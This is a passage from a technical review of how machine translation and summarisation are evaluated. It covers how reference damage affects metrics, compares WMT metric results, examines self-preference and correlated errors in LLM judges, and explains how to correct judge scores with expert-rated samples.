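| Damage to the reference | chrF (%) | BERTScore (%) | UniTE (%) | xCOMET (%) | MetricX (%) |
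|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fragments left in English | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Translation into the wrong language | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 14 |
| Neighbouring passage in its place | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Neighbouring passage added | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Negation added or removed | 6 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Names replaced by other names | 98 | 95 | 65 | 27 | 23 |

Names were the main weakness. For example, one damaged reference credited a painting by Vicente Siso to Pablo Picasso. xCOMET and MetricX failed more often when fewer names were wrong, with failure rates of 38 and 30 percent respectively at the lightest damage. Light damage is the realistic case, because 87 percent of the real reference passages with a name error had exactly one.

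Kim and colleagues also ranked nine translation systems using clean and damaged references. With names swapped in the references, chrF reversed the order of 8 of the 36 system pairs for English to Chinese, the worst result in the study. xCOMET and MetricX reversed one to three pairs, depending on the language. For five of the other six kinds of damage, no metric reversed more than two pairs.

The chrF result probably has another cause. Putting the wrong name into a reference should lower its overlap with a correct translation, but chrF's scores rose by an average of 43 points. GPT-5.5 wrote the references with swapped names, and it probably changed much more than the names, making the wording closer to a machine translation's. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that its versions may have a style of their own. If so, the 98 percent mostly measures how much a machine-rewritten reference helps machine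 translations, and the rates for the trained metrics may be too high as well.

The test also exaggerates how often names are wrong. Three WMT data sets record name errors separately, and these errors were most common in Hebrew to English, where they made up 15 percent of all errors in the reference. Only 30 percent of those reference passages had any error, so perhaps one passage in twenty contained a wrong name.

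A metric could catch a wrong name by checking the source, but chrF and BERTScore don't use the source. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) argues that such metrics measure agreement with a reference rather than translation quality. On this view, a reference is useful evidence about fluency and wording, but only the source can determine what a translation should mean. xCOMET can take both as input and still missed many wrong names. When Kim and colleagues took the lower of its score and that of its reference-free counterpart, the failure rate for the lightest name damage fell from 38 to 21 percent, but only by ignoring the reference for more than half of the passages.

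### When a machine writes the reference

The case for references depends on people having written them from scratch, which was no longer so in WMT's 2026 metrics task. The change seemed to make little difference when Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems with chrF. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.83 using their pseudo-references and 0.82 using human translations of the same passages.

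But GPT-5.5 had written 23 percent of the pseudo-references. Across all the language pairs, it got the highest chrF score of any system, 64.0, while human raters ranked it eighth. chrF has no underlying model, but the references biased it towards GPT-5.5's text.

### Metrics with and without references on the same translations

WMT's 2025 metrics task allows a more direct comparison because some teams entered the same metric with and without a reference. The table shows Lavie and colleagues' results for the 14 language pairs that had human references, and higher is better in every column. The middle column leaves out translation systems that developers had probably tuned on metrics. TASER is a judge that uses OpenAI's o3, and YiSi-1 compares the meanings of words in the translation and the reference.

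| Metric | Uses a reference | System level, all systems | System level, without tuned systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER | Yes | 0.846 | 0.840 | 0.549 |
| TASER | No | 0.833 | 0.836 | 0.499 |
| MetricX-25 | Yes | 0.727 | 0.749 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | No | 0.681 | 0.747 | 0.524 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.484 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
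| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.770 | 0.764 | 0.553 |

For whole systems, GPT-4.1 without a reference did as well as TASER with one. MetricX did benefit from the reference, but the benefit almost disappeared when Lavie and colleagues left out systems tuned on metrics, so the reference seems to have helped mainly by limiting those systems' advantage. A reference doesn't do this for every trained metric, since COMET-22 uses one and still improved by 0.06 without the tuned systems. chrF, YiSi-1 and BERTScore hardly changed, which suggests that developers don't tune on them.

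The argument about favoured outputs applies most directly to likelihood-based metrics. One of these, UvA-MT, scored translations by their average log-probability under a Gemma model. Its system-level score of 0.466 was the lowest in the comparison. The same Gemma model had also competed in the translation task, so some of the translations UvA-MT scored were the model's own.

On single passages, the three simplest reference-based metrics in the table ranked highest. This surprised Lavie and colleagues, because trained metrics had done better in recent years. They suggest the 2025 test may be the cause, since it had harder and longer passages, fewer passages per language pair, and a wider range of languages and translation quality. They also say the result needs more analysis. Switching to another measure of system-level agreement barely changed the scores, but that check doesn't address single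 passages.

The way WMT chose passages for human rating may have contributed. Raters saw only the half of the passages whose translations differed most, as measured by chrF. A metric that counts shared characters can distinguish translations more easily when they differ a lot.

The reference-free scores on single passages were also low in absolute terms. Lavie and colleagues included a deliberately handicapped metric that evaluates the translation without the source or a reference. It scored 0.494 on this measure, slightly above GPT-4.1 and CometKiwi, even though both of those use the source.

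Reference quality mattered too. Lavie and colleagues compared the language pairs where raters had ranked the human reference clearly first with three where it had ranked around the middle: English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German. In the second group, the system-level scores of the matching metrics were 0.14 to 0.16 lower, and those of ten reference-free metrics were 0.11 to 0.20 higher. But the first group includes Icelandic, Estonian and Egyptian Arabic, which language models handle less well than Russian or Chinese, so the reference-free metrics may have done better in the second group because of the languages rather than because the references were worse.

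The 2025 result for single passages did not recur in 2026. *Hy-MT3* reproduces WMT's figures for eight language pairs:

| Metric | Uses a reference | System level | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.724 | 0.426 |

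The best judges now lead at both levels without using a reference, while CometKiwi, which also uses none, comes last. The quality of the underlying model seems to matter more than whether the metric uses a reference. The two years aren't strictly comparable, because WMT changed its measure for single passages and the 2026 references came from machine output.

These comparisons mostly show how well metrics rank machine systems. They can't show whether reference-based metrics score human writing fairly, because the human translation is usually the reference, and chrF would give it a perfect score. A fair test needs a second human translation and expert ratings of both human translations and the machine output. The 73 error-free German passages are a small step towards such a test, but Kim and colleagues don't report how machine translations of those passages scored.

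### Summaries

Relying on a single reference is a worse problem for summaries, because two good summaries can differ in content as well as wording. If an article contains ten facts worth reporting, a good summary has room for four, and two people choose independently and at random, their summaries will share 1.6 facts on average. A faultless summary would contain only 40 percent of the reference's facts. Real writers agree more than this, since some facts are clearly central, but the less they agree, the more a metric with a single reference will underrate good summaries.

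More references can fix this part of the problem. If each summary has a 60 percent chance of omitting a given fact, five independent summaries would together cover about 92 percent of the facts (1 − 0.6^5). In translation, the source fixes the content, so extra references can only add alternative wordings.

References that cover the facts don't help much if the metric still counts matching word pairs, as ROUGE-2's weak results on SummEval showed. Poor references, such as the CNN and Daily Mail highlights, don't help either, because a metric that rewards similarity to them can push systems towards worse summaries.

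## How should generated text be evaluated when there is no reference?

Deutsch and colleagues (2022) advise that researchers can report reference-free scores as diagnostics, or statistics that help to explain how a system behaves, but should not treat a higher score as progress. They also recommend calling the metrics "quality estimation", because "reference-free metric" suggests a substitute for a reference-based one. Where references are missing, they would rather see money spent on collecting references than on improving reference-free metrics.

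Their reason for the first recommendation still holds. Developers who aim for a high score end up competing to find outputs that the metric scores highly. The inflated scores of tuned systems in WMT's 2025 test are an example. But practice has gone against the recommendation. WMT used reference-free scores to help decide which systems human raters would see, and by 2026 the best language-model judges ranked machine systems well without a reference.

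The recommendation to collect references is now weaker because references can be too literal, contain errors or be worse than the machine output. Spending the same money on expert ratings of a sample of outputs avoids these problems and lets evaluators correct the metric's scores. The survey by Ito and colleagues still uses the term "reference-free" for every kind of text generation and treats "quality estimation" as a synonym.

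### Fluency and faithfulness

Deutsch and colleagues wanted to keep some reference-free evaluation, because a reference does little to show whether a translation reads smoothly or whether a summary is faithful to its document. They accepted that metrics for these qualities have the same weaknesses as other reference-free metrics, but they had no better method to offer. In their example, researchers can report perplexity as a rough sign of fluency, but if researchers tried to minimise it, the most fluent summariser would by definition be the language model that computes it.

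Fluency scores are probably the more likely of the two to favour machine text. Machine text tends to be more predictable than human text, but the professionals in Popov and colleagues' test found the human translation the most fluent. A metric that measures fluency by predictability could easily rank machine translations above the human one.

Faithfulness is easier to check because it breaks down into narrow questions that the source can answer. Besides question answering, Ito and colleagues describe several ways to automate such checks, each with a known gap:

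- An entailment model decides whether one text implies another. Models trained on the standard datasets did not work well on summaries without further adaptation.
- Back-translation turns the output into the source language again and compares it with the original. The result depends on how good the reverse translator is.
- Comparing names and other key expressions finds obvious omissions, but it misses an added "not".

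Faithfulness metrics can also rely on shortcuts, as FactCC and DAE did when they gave higher scores to copied text. Faithfulness metrics are most useful when they identify a specific claim that someone can check.

### Which uses does the bias threaten?

The safest use of reference-free metrics is flagging doubtful outputs for a person to review. This only requires bad outputs to score lower than good ones, and a mistake leads to a wasted review or a missed error rather than a wrong conclusion about which system is better.

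Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, tested whether language models can find bad translations without a reference. Three models translated 15,493 passages into English from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Three stronger models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) then graded 3,000 of the translations without a reference, using GEMBA. To find out which translations were bad, Metzger had a panel of models compare them with a published human translation, and the panel found major errors in 207. Reviewing the lowest-graded 10 percent would have caught 81.6 percent of those 207.

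That figure is too favourable, because the same three models supplied both the grades and the error labels. An error that all three overlooked would not count as a miss. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, therefore labelled 500 of the translations by hand and found 91 major errors. The 50 translations with the lowest grades contained 43 of them.

The table shows how often a randomly chosen translation with a major error got a worse grade than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing would give 50 percent. The weaker judges were about as strong as the translators, and none of them graded its own translations.

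| Judges | Using the models' error labels (%) | Using Metzger's labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the translators | 97 | 92 |
| About as strong as the translators | 89 | 79 |

Some of the drop in agreement with human labels may come from the choice of the 500 translations, which included many borderline cases. The stronger judges were still clearly useful. Anyone who relies on such a judge should also review a few randomly chosen high-scoring outputs, since a judge is likely to miss mistakes that it would make itself.

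Comparing two versions of one system is a little riskier. Both versions probably resemble the metric's underlying model to about the same degree, so most of any preference for similar models cancels out, but a bias remains if the change affects something the metric rewards. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a developer adds style rules to make a feedback-writing system's answers plainer and shorter. On 60 test items, a judge scores the new version 0.08 points lower out of 25, which is effectively a tie. But this judge tends to reward length (the correlation is 0.43), so a penalty for shorter answers may have offset a gain from better style. If developers tuned the new version on the metric, or trained it on text from the judge's own model, it may instead score too high.

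The risk is greater when the systems come from different developers, because a judge can be related to only one of them. Awuni and colleagues measured a preference for related systems that was large enough to change the ranking of systems of similar quality.

Reference-free metrics are most vulnerable to bias when they compare machine text with human text, because the systems' outputs may all share patterns with the judge models that human writing lacks. A claim that a system writes better than people therefore needs human ratings.

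### Choose an evaluator from another model family

The main reason to avoid a judge related to the model being evaluated is that it may favour that model's text, but a judge can also score its own text too low.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models as judges of answers of roughly equal quality. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers paired answers whose average grades differed by at most 0.25. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer both times in 74 percent of pairs. When neither answer was its own, it picked a given answer both times in 43 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19 and 42 percent, so it favoured other models' answers over its own. In total, eight models favoured their own answers, nine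 favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference.

Subtracting the second figure, the baseline, probably doesn't remove general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it does. In each pair of other models' answers, either the longer or the shorter one can be the "given answer", so the preference averages out of the baseline. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. For someone choosing a judge, the cause matters less than the fact that the judge's own system gets the wrong score.

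An unrelated judge must also judge well enough. In Metzger's test, barring the weaker judges from grading their own translations did not make up for their weakness. If the best available judge is related to one of the systems, researchers can use it to compare the others and report the results with and without that judge.

Company names are only a rough guide to which models make similar errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that judges' errors on the same items had an average correlation of 0.39 for models from different families and about 0.44 for models from the same family. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

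### Use a panel, but don't count its members as independent votes

A panel of judges reduces the influence of any one judge's quirks, but how much it helps depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. If one judge overrates machine text by 12 points, another scores it accurately and a third underrates it by 9, their average is only 1 point too high. If all three overrate it, by 12, 9 and 6 points, the average is 9 points too high, and adding more judges with similar biases won't reduce the error.

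Kohli tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families on three collections of sentence pairs. In two of them, the judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible explanation of a situation. For each item, 100 people had given their answer, and Kohli took the majority answer as correct. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how many independent judges a panel is worth, given the number of judges k and the average correlation φ between their errors:

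effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

On the first collection, the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. By the same measure, ten human annotators were equivalent to between four and six independent ones.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items in that collection, and the best single judge on 71.8 percent. On the other two collections, the best judge beat the panel, by 84.2 to 77.7 percent and 91.2 to 88.7 percent. Unanimous verdicts were more reliable than split ones but were still wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

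Kohli tried several remedies, and most of them failed:

- Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the possible answers and making the judges' outputs more random all left the panel at about 2.2 effective votes.
- Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9.
- Keeping only the best judge from each family also lowered it to 1.9.
- Giving more weight to accurate judges, even with the correct answers available for setting the weights, raised accuracy on the first collection by only 0.2 points.

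These tasks had a fixed set of answers, and judges may agree less when they grade translations or essays. A panel is still useful when nobody knows which judge is best, since finding out takes human labels. On the first collection, the majority vote was right on only 63 percent of the items where the judges disagreed, so those are good ones to send to a person.

Other changes to the prompt have reduced self-preference more. Yang and colleagues had four strongly biased judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then picked the answer that won on most of these qualities. This reduced the measured bias by 31.5 percent on average. Most of the gain came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9 percent, so the other three must have improved by only about 10 to 20 percent. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes made the bias slightly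 worse.

*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes a more invasive method, which adjusts the judge's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads. On news summaries, the method reversed up to 97 percent of the self-preferences that the researchers considered unwarranted. It requires access to the model's activations, which users of commercial judges don't have.

All these studies of self-preference used other models to decide which answers were equally good or which preferences were unwarranted. *Beyond the Surface*, which found that a judge's response style affects its self-preference, used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 for this. A remedy for self-preference can do well in such a test without reducing any bias that the judge shares with those models, including a bias against human writing.

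### Keep the judging metric out of tuning

A metric used to train a system or choose its outputs will overrate those outputs, and related metrics often will too. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) addresses this by using CometKiwi only to choose among candidate translations. It evaluates the results with five other metrics, including BLEU and MetricX, all computed with references, and with human ratings of the English-to-Japanese translations using the ESA protocol.

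Some of those safeguards require references. Pombal and colleagues found that trained metrics can share one another's errors, so developers who tuned a system on CometKiwi would do better to evaluate it with a language-model judge than with another trained metric. But if a judge supplied the training reward, other judges are suspect too, and the developers should say what they tuned on and rely on human ratings.

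The texts used to adjust the judge's prompt should also be separate from the human-rated sample. Researchers often read a few of the judge's mistakes and reword the prompt to prevent them. Arawjo warns that if the texts it misjudged are later included in the human-rated sample, the judge will look more accurate on that sample than it is elsewhere.

### Include human-written texts and check for length

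Deutsch and colleagues scored the human references alongside the systems' outputs. Evaluators without references can include the same control on a smaller scale by commissioning human texts for 100 or 200 of the inputs. The metric scores these texts in the same way as the machine texts, without using them as references. The residual test then shows whether the human texts score lower than machine texts of the same quality.

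The control texts should come from several writers, since quality varies even among professionals. The writers have to start from scratch, because corrected machine output keeps much of the machine's wording and would not work as a control.

Length needs a separate check because it is one of the most common shortcuts. The simplest method is to take pairs of texts for the same input and compare how often the metric and the experts prefer the longer one. Longer summaries may be better if they cover more of the article, so a metric that prefers them isn't necessarily biased. But if the metric prefers the longer text 70 percent of the time and the experts prefer it 52 percent of the time, the metric is rewarding length itself. When the human texts are shorter, this looks like a bias against human writing, but it is easier to fix, for example by asking all the systems for outputs of similar length.

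### Have experts rate a random sample from every system

Researchers often have people rate some of the outputs, and if the judge agrees well with those ratings, they trust it for the rest. Arawjo simulated this practice with judges that had a systematic bias. The two systems being compared were equally good, so a statistical test should have found a difference only 5 percent of the time. With yes-or-no verdicts, the test found a false difference about 37 percent of the time even when the judge's chance-corrected agreement with people was 0.81. With ratings on a short scale, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level that researchers conventionally call "almost perfect".

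A small bias in a judge probably affects the test result more when the judge has little random error, because large random error hides the bias. When the random error is small, the bias shows up in the test as a real difference between the systems.

The ratings are more useful for measuring the judge's average error on each system, and for this the sample has to be random. If researchers pick outputs that look interesting or on which the metrics disagree, the average error in the sample won't match that in the rest of the outputs. Arawjo also recommends rating outputs for the same inputs when the systems share a test set, and collecting at least 30 ratings per system.

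Thirty passages is a minimum, and detecting small differences takes many more. At the pace of the professional translators in Popov and colleagues' study, rating 200 passages takes about 21 hours per system, which is a lot of work but far less than rating a whole test set.

### Correct the scores with the sample

Statisticians introduced a way to combine the two kinds of score in 2023, under the name *prediction-powered inference*. In its simplest form, it adds the average error found in the rated sample to the metric's average over all the texts:

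corrected mean = metric mean on all texts + mean of (expert rating − metric score) on the rated texts

In this invented example, a metric scores 10,000 texts from each of two systems, and experts rate 200 from each.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Metric mean, all 10,000 texts | 84 | 81 |
| Metric mean, the 200 rated texts | 84.5 | 80.5 |
| Expert mean, the 200 rated texts | 78.5 | 79.5 |
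| Average of expert rating minus metric score | −6 | −1 |
| Corrected mean | 78 | 80 |

The metric put System A ahead by 3 points, but it overrated A by 6 points and B by only 1, so the corrected scores put B ahead by 2. The correction works whether A's score was inflated because A is related to the metric's underlying model, writes longer texts or was tuned on the metric, since the error is measured on A's own outputs. The error can differ between systems, so researchers can't measure it on one system and apply it to another.

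The corrected scores are still uncertain. Suppose the differences between expert and metric scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Each system's average difference then has a standard error of 10 / √200, or about 0.7 points, and the gap between the two systems has a standard error of about 1.0. The metric's averages over 10,000 texts add almost no error. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 4 points, so B is probably better, but we would need more ratings to be sure. With 800 rated texts per system, the standard error of the gap would fall to 0.5.

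The experts also put B ahead, by 79.5 to 78.5, but the metric helps show whether the texts they rated were typical. System A's 200 rated texts scored half a point higher on the metric than its texts in general, so the sample was probably a little too favourable to A, and B's was probably a little too harsh. The correction adjusts for both. If the expert ratings have a standard deviation of 16 points, the gap has a standard error of 1.6 based on those ratings alone and 1.0 after the correction.

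*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the method to judges that give pass-or-fail verdicts. It shows that the corrected estimate is right on average for any number of texts, and gives a formula for its variance:

variance = p(1 − p) / n + [(1 − θ)(1 − q₀) + θ(1 − q₁) − (θ − p)²] / m

Here θ is the true share of good texts, p is the share the judge passes, q₁ and q₀ are the probabilities that the judge is right about a good text and a bad one, n is the number of texts only the judge has rated, and m is the number people have also rated.

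Suppose 70 percent of a system's outputs are good, and the judge passes 95 percent of the good ones but also 40 percent of the bad ones. It then passes 78.5 percent of all outputs, which is 8.5 points too many. If 200 human ratings are used to correct the judge's results on 10,000 texts, the estimate has a standard error of about 2.7 points, compared with 3.2 for the human ratings alone. The judge reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but most of the precision comes from the human ratings.

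How much a judge helps depends on how closely its scores follow the experts' on single texts. A later version of the method gives the metric's scores a weight, which is small when they are uninformative. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human ratings that the combination is worth:

effective ratings = rated texts / (1 − ρ² × (1 − rated texts / all texts))

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. With 200 rated texts out of 10,000 and a correlation of 0.63 (ρ² = 0.4), the result is about 330. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge not worth using if ρ² is below 0.2.

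MetricX and CometKiwi, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.07, both fall short of Arawjo's minimum on the translations that raters liked best in WMT's 2025 data. MetricX would make 200 ratings as informative as about 265, and CometKiwi would add almost nothing. These figures are rough because the correlations come from a selected group of translations, but they suggest that the metrics save the least human work where systems are hardest to tell apart.

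Human-written texts can be treated as another system's output in the same calculation. If there are only 200 of them and experts have rated them all, the experts' average rating can be used without the metric.

The correction aligns the scores with the raters' judgments. If the raters work too fast and miss errors, as WMT's did on the translations that Popov and colleagues re-examined, the corrected scores will not reflect those errors either.
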